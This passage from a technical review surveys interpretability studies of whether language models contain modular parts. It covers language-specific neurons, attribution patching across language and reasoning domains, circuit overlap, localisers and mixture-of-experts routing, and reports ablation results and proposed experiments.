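| Vietnamese, by CRANE | 35.2 | 28.2 | 22.3 | 0.47 |
| English, by CRANE | 34.8 | 28.0 | 28.1 | 0.33 |
| Chinese, by CRANE | 43.7 | 33.1 | 33.4 | 0.08 |
| Random, same number as for Chinese | 43.8 | 31.7 | 36.0 | 0.15 |

CRANE found more important neurons than LAPE, but they were not very specific. Zeroing the Vietnamese neurons reduced Vietnamese performance to the level of guessing and also removed about half of the model's advantage over guessing in English. Precision was 0.58 and recall 0.40, for a score of 0.47. If English had lost as much as Vietnamese, precision would have been 0.50 and the score still 0.44. A fairly high score can therefore result from a lot of damage with little selectivity. For Chinese, CRANE's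 neurons did worse than random ones. Le and Li describe the specialisation as selective but not exclusive.

LAPE's low scores seem to contradict Tang and colleagues, who found clear damage with the same method in the same model. One likely reason is that Tang and colleagues measured how well the model predicted text, while Le and Li measured whether it chose the right answer. Neurons that help to produce Vietnamese words may not be needed to pick the letter of an answer. Armstrong and colleagues' language and subject experiments differ in the same way, so part of the contrast they found may come from the measures rather than the domains.

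### Neurons that are quiet in their own language

LAPE counts a neuron as active only if its activation is above zero. Many recent models use an activation function that also produces small negative values, which this rule ignores. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (preprint, September 2026) proposes comparing the whole range of a neuron's activations in each language instead.

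For each neuron and each pair of languages, the method measures how much the neuron's two activation distributions overlap, from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical). It then divides the languages into the two groups that overlap least and assigns the neuron to the smaller group. A neuron might be assigned to French alone, or to Chinese and Japanese together. In the main tests, the researchers kept the 1% of candidates with the least overlap.

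They also changed the ablation, setting each neuron to its average activation in the other languages instead of to zero. The table shows how much this choice mattered in Llama-3.1-8B, with damage measured in nats on text in the neurons' own language.

| Neurons | Number | Set to zero | Set to the other languages' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, by LAPE | 61 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| English, by distribution | 188 | 0.011 | 1.466 |
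| Spanish, by distribution | 616 | 0.165 | 1.843 |
| Vietnamese, by distribution | 199 | 0.881 | 1.662 |

In the three models with a reported figure, 63% to 72% of the English neurons had a negative average activation on English text. In Llama-3.1-8B, the English neurons had an average activation of 0.05 on English and 0.69 on other languages. Setting them to zero barely changed their activations on English text, which explains the tiny loss.

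These neurons might be better described as signals that the text is not English. Setting them to the other languages' average turns that signal on in an English sentence, and the model's predictions get worse because the signal is misleading. The experiment shows that the model responds to the signal, but not that it needs these neurons to process English. In a steering experiment that fits this reading, changing the English neurons with negative averages, together with those for the new language, switched the output from English to that language 75% of the time. Changing the English neurons with positive averages instead did so only 15% of the time.

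The controls were stronger than in the earlier studies. The researchers moved the activations of random neurons in the same layers by an equivalent amount. This added 0.013 nats on average, compared with 1.198 for the selected neurons, so the damage did not come only from the size of the change. Patching the selected neurons also lowered accuracy in their own language by 4.9 points on reading comprehension and 9.4 on mathematics, while accuracy in other languages changed by less than 0.2 points on average.

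Chinese was an exception. The method found only 27 neurons for Chinese alone, and changing them had almost no effect. It found 232 for Chinese and Japanese together, and changing those added 1.24 nats in Chinese and 0.92 in Japanese. Armstrong and colleagues got a very clean result for Chinese in Mistral, but they tested no Japanese text, so some of their Chinese neurons may be neurons for characters that both languages use.

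### Which of the five premises hold

For academic subjects, these studies do not fully establish any of the five premises. Armstrong and colleagues did not compare their probe with a classifier that uses only word counts or with an untrained model, so vocabulary may explain its accuracy. They did not remove the subject information the probe detects, so it is unclear whether the models use it. Their ablations give weak evidence that the models use partly different neurons for different subjects, but a single random set is not enough to rule out artefacts.

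The evidence is much better for languages. Languages differ partly in script and vocabulary, so there is less reason to rule these out as causes of the clusters, provided that the language labels are not taken to mean more than such differences. Steering experiments show that models use information about language, and ablations show that predicting text in different languages depends on partly different neurons. Controls with matched layers make an artefact unlikely for most of the languages tested, but not for English, where the damage depends on the value that replaces the activations. There is therefore good evidence that some languages are causally separable, but much less for pairs such as Chinese and Japanese.

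No study here establishes the last premise, replaceability, even for languages. Armstrong and colleagues removed one language's neurons without retraining, and prediction in the other domains was almost unchanged, which meets part of the requirement. But nobody kept the remaining weights fixed and then either retrained those neurons from scratch or replaced them with neurons from another model.

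## Language, formal, social and physical reasoning: which tasks share neurons

Researchers can also group tasks by the kind of operation they require. For example, working out if a chain sinks takes physical reasoning, whether the question comes from a physics exam or a pirate story. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas, Fedorenko and de Varda, 2026) groups tasks this way and makes the strongest recent case for modules in dense language models. It reports that tasks of the same kind rely on overlapping sets of neurons, mostly separate from those used for other kinds.

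Han and colleagues chose four domains that neuroscientists link to different networks in the human brain. Eight language tasks test grammar and word meaning. Twenty formal reasoning tasks cover arithmetic, logic and computer code. Nine physical tasks involve judging, for example, whether an object floats or sinks, and nine social tasks involve judging what someone feels, believes or wants, or whether an action is acceptable. Han and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has checked many of these tasks against brain activity, so sorting them into the four domains is partly a hypothesis. They studied six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters, whose average scores in each domain were between 81% and 85%.

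### Attribution patching on one pair of sentences

Each task consists of minimal pairs, which are pairs of prompts with a small difference that changes the right answer. For example, the model should continue "The keys on the table" with "are" and "The key on the table" with "is".

Patching a neuron with its activation from the second prompt would show how much it matters for this choice. But Qwen2.5-32B has about 1.8 million neurons, and each would need its own run. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once:

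attribution of neuron i = (zᵢ on the original − zᵢ on the alternative) × gᵢ

Here zᵢ is the neuron's activation. The gradient gᵢ is the rate at which the model's preference for "are" over "is" rises as that activation rises. The preference is the difference between the scores that the model gives the two words before it converts scores into probabilities. Three invented neurons show how the formula works:

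| Neuron | Activation with "keys" | Activation with "key" | Gradient | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responds to plurals and affects the verb | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Responds to plurals but does not affect the verb | 3.0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Affects the verb but responds equally to both | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0 |

Patching the top neuron should lower the preference for "are" by about 0.6. This is an estimate because the gradient is the slope at one point, and the slope may change as the activation moves from 2.0 to 0.5.

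The bottom neuron might be essential for producing any verb, but its attribution is zero because its activation is the same in both sentences. Attribution patching therefore finds neurons that carry the difference between the two versions and misses others that the task may require. Han and colleagues also calculated the scores only at the last token before the answer, which leaves out anything a neuron contributes at earlier words.

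For each task, they added up each neuron's scores over all the pairs and kept the 0.1% of the model's neurons with the highest positive totals. This came to between 1,311 and 2,523 neurons, depending on the model.

### Overlap and damage by domain

To compare two tasks, Han and colleagues divided the number of neurons in both sets by the number in at least one. The average overlap was 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. In Qwen2.5-32B, where each set has about 1,770 neurons, these overlaps correspond to about 400 and 100 shared neurons. Two random sets of that size would share about two, so even tasks in different domains share far more neurons than expected by chance. Still, when two tasks are in the same domain, more than three-quarters of each task's top neurons are typically absent from the other's set.

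An algorithm that grouped the tasks using only these overlaps nearly recovered the four domains. Its grouping scored 0.78, where 1 is a perfect match and chance gives about 0.

The researchers then tested whether the neurons for one task mattered for another. For example, they could run the model on "The keys on the table" but give the top addition neurons the activations they would have on "The key on the table". If the addition neurons also handle grammatical number, the model should shift towards "is". They did this for all 2,070 combinations of a source task and a different target task. A model got a pair right only if it chose correctly on both versions, which would happen 25% of the time by guessing.

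| Domain | Overlap within the domain (%) | Overlap with other domains (%) | Points lost on other tasks in the domain | Points lost in other domains | Points lost when other domains' neurons are ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 9.9 | 1.0 | 20.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Formal reasoning | 14.2 | 3.1 | 32.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Physical reasoning | 12.7 | 4.7 | 16.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Social reasoning | 8.6 | 3.0 | 7.9 | 2.0 | 3.7 |

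Across all combinations, ablation lowered scores by an average of 25.9 points within domains and 2.5 points between them. Formal reasoning dominates the within-domain average because it accounts for 380 of the 580 combinations. If each domain counted equally, the average would be 19.1. In addition, nine of the 20 formal tasks are variants of arithmetic, such as adding two or three numbers, in digits or in words. These tasks would probably share neurons even if arithmetic, logic and code had little in common.

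The evidence is strongest for language. Ablating the neurons for one language task harmed other language tasks and almost nothing else, and ablating the neurons for other domains hardly affected language. Han and colleagues do not report ablating random neurons, but the cross-domain ablations, which did little harm, are a stricter control because they removed the same number of neurons, all important for some task.

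The result for social reasoning is weak. Disabling the neurons for a social task lowered scores by 7.9 points on other social tasks and 2.0 points on tasks in other domains, but neither this difference nor the one in the reverse direction was statistically significant. The social tasks vary widely, and it isn't obvious why neurons used to recognise who is whose boss would also help judge whether an action is moral. The models may also spread social reasoning over more than the top 0.1% of neurons.

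### Beyond the top 0.1%

The separation weakens as the sets grow. In the next table, the overlaps are averages over the six models. The losses are for Qwen2.5-32B alone, with each domain weighted equally.

| Share of neurons per task | Overlap within domains (%) | Overlap between domains (%) | Points lost within domains | Points lost between domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 12.8 | 2.4 | 15.0 | 1.2 |
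| 0.1% | 12.9 | 3.0 | 18.3 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 9.8 | 4.7 | 29.0 | 6.2 |
| 5% | 14.1 | 10.2 | 43.0 | 16.6 |

Han and colleagues point out that larger sets overlap more by chance, but two random sets that each contain 5% of the neurons would overlap by only about 2.6%. Chance therefore accounts for only about a quarter of the 10.2% overlap at the bottom of the table. The neurons with the largest estimated effects are fairly specific to a domain, and those ranked lower are much less so.

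The size of the damage depends even more on the kind of ablation. Giving a neuron its activation on the alternative prompt pushes the model towards the wrong answer, while setting it to zero or to its average only removes information. In Qwen2.5-32B, the loss within domains fell from 18.3 points to 5.0 when neurons were set to zero instead, and to 4.5 when they were set to their average. The loss in other domains was below one point with either method, so the effect was still selective. But the model could evidently solve most problems without the top neurons for a related task, so other neurons must be able to compensate. Han and colleagues zeroed 5% of the neurons to make the damage visible in the single answer about the rubber band.

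These experiments are good evidence that small sets of influential neurons are causally separable, at least for language and formal reasoning, but they do not show that a whole domain's computation is separable. Han and colleagues also did not test replacement.

### Could shared vocabulary explain the pattern?

Tasks in the same domain often use similar words. Social tasks mention people and feelings, and physical tasks mention objects and materials. Neurons that respond to these words could produce the same pattern without doing any reasoning.

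Han and colleagues first checked this with GPT-2 small (124 million parameters). It got both versions right for 77% of the language pairs, but only 3% of the formal, 5% of the physical and 9% of the social pairs. The last three scores are far below the 25% expected from guessing because GPT-2 usually gave the same answer for both versions. Overlap within domains was 2.67 times the overlap between them. Without the language tasks, the ratio fell to 1.57 and was barely detectable statistically. GPT-2 thus separated language from the other domains, but hardly separated the three kinds of reasoning. Since it does represent the meanings of social and physical words, Han and colleagues conclude that those meanings do not create the finer divisions.

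The comparison shows that the procedure does not find four modules in every network that receives these prompts. It is weaker evidence against the vocabulary explanation, because attribution patching measures how a model reacts to the difference between two versions of a prompt, and GPT-2 barely reacts to that difference in the reasoning tasks. A larger model might react strongly through neurons that respond to emotion words or the names of materials.

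As a second check, Han and colleagues measured the similarity of the tasks' prompts in four ways and tried to recover the domains from each measure. They also compared the neuron overlap of task pairs from the same domain with that of pairs from different domains, after adjusting for prompt similarity.

| Measure of similarity | Match with the four domains | Domain effect left after adjusting for it |
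|---|---|---|
| Neuron overlap | 0.78 | |
| Sentence vectors from SBERT | 0.39 | 0.14 |
| Word vectors from GloVe | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| Word counts, giving rarer words more weight | 0.12 | 0.38 |
| Qwen2.5-32B's own input vectors | 0.04 | 0.42 |

The right-hand column gives the extra overlap of same-domain pairs in standard deviations. All four values are statistically significant, so no measure of the prompts accounts for the whole pattern. But adjusting for similarity as measured by SBERT, a model trained to judge whether sentences mean similar things, leaves an effect only about a third as large as adjusting for the other measures. Much of the domain structure therefore correlates with the meaning of the prompts. The adjustment may also remove part of a real effect, because sentence vectors might reflect the kind of reasoning a prompt requires.

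The two checks make it unlikely that shared words alone produce the four groups. They do not rule out an effect of the answers, because all four measures cover only the prompts. Arithmetic problems and many of the coding problems have numbers as answers, so they could share neurons that promote number tokens just before the answer. Prompt layout may also contribute to the grouping, since seven of the nine physical tasks use the same template with two solved examples.

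A better control would keep the words and the answers but remove the reasoning. In one of the social tasks, Ali wins or loses a competition and the model has to infer how he feels. The control could keep the question but state in the text that Ali feels joyful or sad. If the neurons for this copying task and for inferring emotions overlapped as much as those for two inference tasks, the shared neurons would probably be neurons for emotion words.

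### Whole circuits for ten tasks

In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025; published in *Computational Linguistics* in 2026), Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle looked for everything a model needs for a task, not only its most influential neurons. They compared five "formal" tasks, which require getting the form of language right, such as making a verb agree with its subject, with five "functional" tasks, which require using language for something else, such as naming a country's capital. The names "form tasks" and "use tasks" are clearer here, because the paper's terms are unrelated to formal reasoning and functional modularity.

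They studied five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They treated each model as a network of attention heads and feed-forward layers, with connections from each component to later ones. A circuit is a small set of these connections that is enough to perform a task. To test one, they run the model on a prompt such as "The keys on the cabinet", but every connection outside the circuit carries the activations from the alternative prompt. They then calculate

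faithfulness = (circuit's score − alternative score) / (full model's score − alternative score)

For verb agreement, the score is the probability of plural verbs minus the probability of singular ones. Suppose the full model scores 0.8 on the original prompt and −0.6 when everything comes from the alternative prompt. A circuit that scores 0.6 then has a faithfulness of 1.2/1.4, or about 0.86. The researchers looked for the smallest circuit with a faithfulness of at least 0.85.

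A refined version of attribution patching ranked the connections. It calculates the gradient at several points between the two prompts instead of at one, which helps when the gradient changes between them. On average, the circuits needed from 0.7% of a model's connections for verb agreement to 3.0% for reporting the colour of an object mentioned earlier.

If the models had a single language module, the circuits for form tasks should share many connections with one another and few with those for use tasks. The median overlap was 0.15 between two form tasks, 0.11 between two use tasks, and 0.11 between a form task and a use task. Nearly identical tasks overlapped much more, reaching 0.43 for naming a country's capital and naming a capital's country. Every circuit included all the feed-forward layers. Removing the connections shared by all circuits cut each circuit's size by at least half, but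 lowered the median overlap only to 0.10.

Hanna and colleagues then ran each circuit on the other tasks. Median faithfulness was 0.11 when a circuit for one form task was run on another form task, and 0.14 when a circuit for one use task was run on another use task. Between the two groups, it was 0.01 in one direction and 0.05 in the other. Circuits therefore transfer better within a group than between groups, though a typical circuit recovers only about a tenth of the performance on a related task.

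Overlap and performance on the other task can disagree because overlap counts every connection equally. Two circuits might share only a few connections, but these could be the ones with the largest effects. Hanna and colleagues therefore consider performance on the other task a valid and important measure. When they repeated the analysis with whole components or individual units, this measure separated the form tasks from the use tasks more clearly, but overlap still showed no common language region.

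These results conflict less with Han and colleagues' than they first appear to. Two language tasks overlap by about 10% in one study and 15% in the other. The main difference is in the overlap between language tasks and other tasks, which is 1% in Han and colleagues' top 0.1% of neurons and 11% in the other study's whole circuits. When Han and colleagues widened their sets to 5% of the neurons, overlap between domains rose to 10.2%. The studies compare different units, so the figures need not match exactly, but both show considerable sharing once less influential parts are included.

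The choice of tasks also matters. Five of the eight language tasks in Han and colleagues' study test agreement, three of them between words such as "these" and the noun that follows. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) reports that tasks of this kind share units. Hanna and colleagues chose a more varied set, in which only two of the five form tasks are mainly about agreement.

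### The language network and its localiser

AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, used a simpler method, the localiser, to find language units. In brain imaging, a localiser is a comparison between two conditions that differ in the ability of interest. To find language areas, for example, neuroscientists compare brain activity while people read sentences with activity while they read lists of made-up words.

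AlKhamissi and colleagues gave language models 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 strings of 12 made-up words. They chose the units whose activations were most reliably higher for the sentences. A unit here is an entry of the vector that leaves a layer, not a neuron inside a feed-forward network. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 has 131,072 units in total.

Zeroing even the top 0.125% of these units clearly lowered the scores of ten models on three sets of language tests, while zeroing random units had little effect. With the top 1% zeroed, Llama-3.1-8B continued "The quick brown fox" with "of An O of An O of", but with random units zeroed it still produced "jumps over the lazy dog".

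This shows that the selected units matter, but not that they matter only for language. A model that can produce only fragments would probably also fail to write out the answer to a sum. Hanna and colleagues suggest that the procedure may have picked out a few units with activations up to 20 times larger than those of others in the same layer. Such units are likely to differ greatly in activation on almost any comparison, and disturbing them can severely impair a model's performance in general. Random sets would mostly miss them, so the comparison with random units does not rule out this explanation.

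The units respond somewhat like the human language network. They are more active for normal sentences than for jumbled words, grammatical sentences made of invented words, or jumbled invented words. They also respond more to ordinary language than to equations or computer code. These activation measurements leave open what else depends on the units.

Ablating the units that a reasoning localiser selected hurt performance more than ablating random units in only three of the ten models. The same was true of a social reasoning localiser in four.

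A larger follow-up had more discouraging results. In *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) studied 11 language models and 5 models that also process images, with 3 to 90 billion parameters. To find units for mathematics, they compared hard and easy arithmetic. To find units for social reasoning, they compared stories about a person's false belief with stories about an outdated photograph. Both describe something that is no longer true, but only the false-belief stories require thinking about someone's mind.

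Zeroing the top 1% of units did not reduce performance on the matching tasks significantly more than zeroing random units. On one mathematics test, zeroing the least active units did significantly more damage than zeroing the most active ones. On all three tests of social reasoning, zeroing the mathematics units reduced performance more than zeroing the social units. Jamaa and colleagues note that their comparisons were narrow, since the arithmetic included only addition and subtraction, and suggest using a wider range of material.

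### Why kinds of reasoning separate when subjects hardly do

Han and colleagues found much clearer separation between kinds of reasoning than Armstrong and colleagues found between academic subjects, but the experiments differ in nearly every respect:

| | Armstrong and colleagues | Han and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks grouped by | Subject matter | Kind of operation |
| Neurons chosen by | Average activation | Estimated effect on the answer |
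| Parameters | 1.5 to 7 billion | 24 to 123 billion |
| Share of neurons ablated | 2% | 0.1% |
| Value after ablation | Zero | Value on the alternative prompt |

How the neurons were chosen probably explains part of the contrast. A neuron can be very active on physics questions without affecting the answers, and attribution patching gives such a neuron a low score. The localiser results support this explanation, because Jamaa and colleagues also selected units by their activations and failed to separate mathematics from social reasoning. They tested four of the same models as Han and colleagues.

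This shared set of models also makes size alone an unlikely explanation. If size were enough, the localisers should have worked in models with 70 billion parameters. Among Han and colleagues' six models, the ratio of within-domain to cross-domain damage ranged from 6.1 to 12.3 but did not rise steadily with size. Neither study covers the range between 7 and 24 billion parameters, where something might still change.

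The share of neurons ablated also explains some of the contrast. Armstrong and colleagues ablated 2%, while Han and colleagues' threshold experiment included sets of 1% and 5%. Ablating the 1% set did 4.7 times as much damage within the domain as elsewhere, and ablating the 5% set did 2.6 times as much. At least one of Armstrong and colleagues' models had a similar ratio for subjects, so the headline ratio of about ten overstates the difference between the studies. The replacement value mainly affects how much accuracy is lost, since Han and colleagues' ablations remained selective when it was zero.

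None of this tests whether the grouping itself matters, but there is good reason to think it does, because each academic subject mixes several operations. Answering a biology question may require recalling the name of an organ, doing a calculation or working out what follows from an experiment. History questions also need recall and inference. If neurons specialise in operations, ablating the top neurons for biology would also harm history, and the damage matrix for subjects would be fairly flat even in a network with highly specialised parts.

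Armstrong and colleagues' finding that ablating code neurons impairs performance on mathematics fits this explanation. Han and colleagues similarly found that mathematics tasks share more neurons with code tasks than with physical reasoning tasks. In both cases, mathematics and code share neurons even though they differ in subject matter and vocabulary.

Armstrong and colleagues propose that separate parts form only where the training data use separate tokens. The language results in the larger models count against this, because the language tasks use the same everyday English as the social and physical tasks, yet the neurons they rely on hardly matter outside language. Tokens may still play a role, since formal reasoning, which uses digits and symbols, separates better than physical and social reasoning, which share much of their vocabulary.

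Han and colleagues propose that modules prevent interference between computations. Predicting the next word of a detective novel may require deduction, an understanding of the characters' motives and some knowledge of how bullets travel, all at once. Separate neurons would keep these computations from interfering with one another and let the model improve at one without getting worse at another. Biology and history rarely have to be processed together, which could explain the contrast between operations and subjects. However, Han and colleagues tested only finished models, and showing that interference causes the separation would require varying the interference during training.

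### A crossed experiment

To find out whether neurons specialise by subject or by operation, researchers could vary both in the same experiment. The table gives one prompt for each combination of two subjects and two operations.

| | Addition | Deduction |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | A dish holds 40 cells and gains 25. Does it now hold 65? | Every frog in the pond is green. No green animals there are poisonous. Are the frogs poisonous? |
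| History | A king took power in 1140 and ruled for 25 years. Did his reign end in 1165? | Every consul in the town owned land. No landowners there paid the tax. Did the consuls pay it? |

Each prompt needs an alternative version with the opposite answer, made by changing, for example, 25 to 35 or "No" to "All". Every question has a yes-or-no answer, so the addition tasks cannot share neurons merely because their answers are number words. In each combination, the answer should be "yes" for half of the original prompts and "no" for the other half.

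The researchers would select neurons using biology addition, ablate them, and test the other three combinations. If accuracy fell by 20 points on history addition and by 2 on biology deduction, the neurons would be specific to addition, not biology. The opposite result would mean they are specific to biology. History deduction shares neither the subject nor the operation, so any loss there would measure general damage. The researchers would then repeat this with neurons from each of the other combinations to complete the damage matrix. A full experiment would need more subjects and operations, several wordings of each task, and random sets of neurons for comparison.

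The same prompts could also settle the questions about method. Researchers could select neurons by activation and by attribution, ablate 0.1% and 2% of them, and replace their activations both with zero and with their values on the alternative prompt. Both studies used Qwen2.5 models, so testing a 1.5-billion-parameter and a 32-billion-parameter version would let researchers compare sizes within one family. If operations separate only when attribution patching selects the neurons, the earlier contrast came largely from the selection method. If operations separate under every method and subjects do not, the contrast came from how the tasks were grouped.

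The researchers could also test replacement by resetting the addition neurons' weights to random values and retraining only those weights on biology problems, with the rest of the model frozen. If addition in history problems also recovered, and deduction stayed the same in both subjects, the model would have a replaceable part for addition that does not depend on the subject.

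## Mixture-of-experts models: topic-dependent routing and usable groups of experts

Most of the evidence so far comes from dense models, where researchers have to search for groups of neurons that might be modules. In a mixture-of-experts model, the experts are obvious candidates. If biology questions mostly go to one set of experts and history questions to another, the two sets may look like modules.

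### How the router chooses experts

For each token, the router multiplies the token's vector h by a matrix P, which has one row per expert:

g = Ph

Each entry of g is one expert's score. The router picks the k experts with the highest scores, and the layer adds up their outputs:

output = s₁E₁(h) + s₂E₂(h) + … + sₖEₖ(h)

Here E₁ to Eₖ are the chosen experts, and experts with higher scores get larger weights s. If k is 2 and three experts score 2, 1 and −1, the third is left out, and a common formula gives the other two experts weights of 0.73 and 0.27. Mistral AI's Mixtral uses 2 of 8 experts for each token, and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMoE uses 8 of 64. Some models also have shared experts, which process every token.

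Training usually includes a load-balancing penalty, which grows when some experts receive far more tokens than others. Without it, the router tends to send most tokens to a few experts, leaving the rest poorly trained. The penalty spreads tokens over the experts whether or not the experts have different functions.

Topic-dependent routing shows more than a probe result does, because the network evidently uses the information that determines the routing. But the experts may still compute the same function. Suppose a router sends topic A to expert 1 and topic B to expert 2, and both experts double their input. Setting expert 1's output to zero makes the answers on topic A wrong but leaves those on topic B correct, and setting expert 2's output to zero does the reverse. If a researcher instead removes expert 1 from the router's options, topic A goes to expert 2 and every answer stays correct.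 The same network can therefore show a perfect double dissociation or no damage, depending on whether the router can send the input to another expert.

### Routing follows the geometry of the activations

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, explain topic-dependent routing by the fact that the router is linear. For two tokens with vectors hᵢ and hⱼ, the difference in scores is P(hᵢ − hⱼ). If ‖P‖ is the largest factor by which P can stretch a vector, then

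‖Phᵢ − Phⱼ‖ ≤ ‖P‖ × ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖

An expert's scores for two tokens can differ by at most the distance between the tokens' vectors times the router's maximum stretch. If that stretch is 2 and the vectors are 0.1 apart, no expert's score can differ by more than 0.2. An expert that scores more than 0.4 above another on one token must therefore also score above it on the other token.

Their main result is a sharper version of this bound. Let Π be the projection that keeps only the few directions that account for most of the token vectors. Splitting the difference hᵢ − hⱼ into the part along these directions and the remainder gives

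‖Phᵢ − Phⱼ‖ ≤ ‖PΠ‖ × ‖Π(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖ + ‖P(I − Π)(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖

The last term is small if the vectors have only small components along the remaining directions. In that case, two tokens that are close along the main directions must get similar scores.

A tiny change in scores can change which experts are selected when two are nearly tied. Keeping only the 1,200 most important of 2,048 directions usually left the top-scoring expert the same, but it changed the sixth-place expert for more than 40% of tokens.

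The bound also doesn't guarantee that dissimilar vectors get different scores. A router that scores 64 experts from vectors with 2,048 entries ignores at least 1,984 dimensions, so two very different vectors can get identical scores. In all five models that Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick examined, similar vectors got similar scores, but dissimilar vectors sometimes did too. In their abstract, they describe similarity between vectors as both necessary and sufficient to explain similar expert use, but these measurements support only sufficiency.

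Whole passages of web text and mathematics also used more similar experts when their average vectors were more similar, and passages from different collections tended to have less similar vectors. Topic-dependent routing is therefore to be expected wherever activations cluster by topic, even if the clusters come from vocabulary alone, and it is evidence of representational modularity.

At a finer scale, routing is harder to interpret. The researchers ran three mixture-of-experts models on solutions that 60 language models had written to 30 competition mathematics problems. For each solution, they found the smallest set of experts that covered 80% of the router's choices. They then measured the overlap between two sets by dividing the number of experts in both by the number in at least one.

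Changing which model wrote a solution altered the routing about as much as changing the problem did. Routing overlapped by about 60% between different models' solutions to the same problem, and by about the same amount between one model's solutions to different problems. The overlap was far higher between two solutions to the same problem by the same model.

The 60% figure means little without these comparisons, because sets that cover 80% of the choices can be large. Two random sets that each contained three-quarters of the experts would also overlap by 60%. Every problem was mathematical, so the experiment did not measure how much routing differs between mathematics and other subjects, such as history.

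Routing can also change between a prompt and the model's answer. In the last layers of gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, an exam question and an encyclopedia passage about Wimbledon used nearly identical experts. When only 12 of the 32 experts in each of the last two layers were kept, chosen using a single paragraph of text, the loss on prompts about four topics rose by less than 10%, but the loss on generated answers rose substantially. An ablation tested only on prompts would have wrongly suggested that the removed experts hardly mattered.

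Load balancing affects which parts of a token's vector the router can use. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick write each token's vector as hᵢ = μ + ξᵢ, where μ is common to all tokens and ξᵢ is specific to one. If μ raised some experts' scores more than others', it would push every token towards those experts, so in a simplified model the load-balancing penalty is lowest when μ adds the same amount to every expert's score. This could be a problem when each training batch contains only a few documents. If they are all about biology, the signal for biology is part of μ, and the penalty discourages the router from using it.

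### Experts that serve many unrelated topics

In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) looked for the features that send tokens to each expert in gpt-oss-20b and OLMoE. For each expert, they used sparse autoencoders to select the 20 features with the largest estimated effect on whether the router chose it. They then had a language model describe each feature and clustered the descriptions by meaning into about 50 groups.

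If an expert served one coherent domain, all 20 of its features should fall into a single group. Randomly chosen features would fall into 16.6 groups on average. At the deepest layer tested, an expert's features fell into an average of 11.3 groups in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE. One expert responded to C/C++ preprocessor directives as well as to spices and herbs, and another responded to both medical conditions and electronic components.

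Two details of the method may make the experts look more mixed than they are. First, a broad domain such as medicine could cover several of the 50 groups, so an expert that specializes in medicine could still fail a test that requires a single group. Second, the method assigns each feature to at most one expert. If several experts handle medical text, this rule divides the medical features among them and leaves room on each expert's list for unrelated features. Still, neither detail makes it likely that a typical expert serves just one domain.

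Lasy and colleagues offer two explanations. An expert can handle both preprocessor directives and spices with little interference because the two rarely occur together. Load balancing can have a similar effect because it spreads even a small batch with few subjects across all the experts, which splits each subject among many of them.

They also tested whether descriptions based on many features could predict the routing. A language model read a description of an expert and judged whether the expert would be active on new passages. On a score combining precision and recall, the descriptions reached 0.49 for gpt-oss-20b, compared with 0.30 for lists of each expert's most frequent tokens and 0.26 for always answering "active". The descriptions therefore predict some of the routing but leave much of it unexplained.

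Lasy and colleagues point out that earlier ablation and pruning studies show that an expert is involved in a task, but not that it does nothing else. An expert that is often active on Spanish may still process mostly other text. Deleting it to remove the model's Spanish ability could then damage other abilities that nobody tested.

Experts can form separable groups even if each expert has mixed roles. Choosing 8 of 64 experts allows about 4.4 billion combinations, so a combination can be specific to a topic even if no single expert in it is. The same was true of neurons and subspaces in dense models.

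### Overlapping inputs, useful outputs

Experts chosen for the same token might divide the work by covering different parts of its vector. Tian, Xu and Li (2026), in *Beyond Geometric Complementarity*, tested this idea in six models. For each expert, they found the 128-dimensional subspace that best described the vectors it received. They then calculated

separation = average distance between two experts' subspaces / average variation within one expert

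Variation within an expert was measured by comparing its subspace with subspaces fitted to small neighbourhoods of its own inputs. A ratio well above 1 would mean each expert had its own region of activation space. Across 18 layers, the ratio ranged from 0.776 to 1.060, so the experts' subspaces overlapped heavily.

The experts were not interchangeable, however. Tian and colleagues compared the chosen experts with other sets that received similar amounts of traffic. These other sets left more of the token's vector unexplained in every layer, with a median increase of 28%.

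They also tested whether the additional experts improved the model's predictions. In three of the models, they started with the highest-scoring expert and added the others in order of score. Adding the next expert reduced the loss in 24 of 39 comparisons, and the other 15 were inconclusive. In OLMoE's last layer, the first addition lowered the loss by 0.091 nats and the last by only 0.003.

Experts can receive similar vectors and still compute different things from them, so overlapping inputs do not make an expert redundant.

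Some experts seem redundant when researchers remove them. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) reports an experiment on OLMoE that removed up to seven of the eight chosen experts from one layer at a time. Removing seven raised the loss by less than 0.083 nats on average at the tested early and middle layers, but by 0.431 nats at the last layer. In the earlier layers, almost any method of choosing experts to remove would look harmless, so a small increase in loss there does not show that the right experts were removed.

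### Training groups of experts with EMO

In *EMO*, Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) changed the training so that small groups of experts could work without the rest. All tokens in a document must be routed to experts from the same pool, which can differ between documents. This rule relies on most documents staying within one domain. The researchers do not label any domains.

To find the pool for a document with T tokens, the router first gives each token t a list of probabilities pₜ, one for each expert. The pool consists of the d experts with the highest average probability:

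pool = top d experts by (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_T) / T

Suppose there are four experts, the pool holds two, and each token uses one:

| Token | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Second | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Third | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Average | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.20 |

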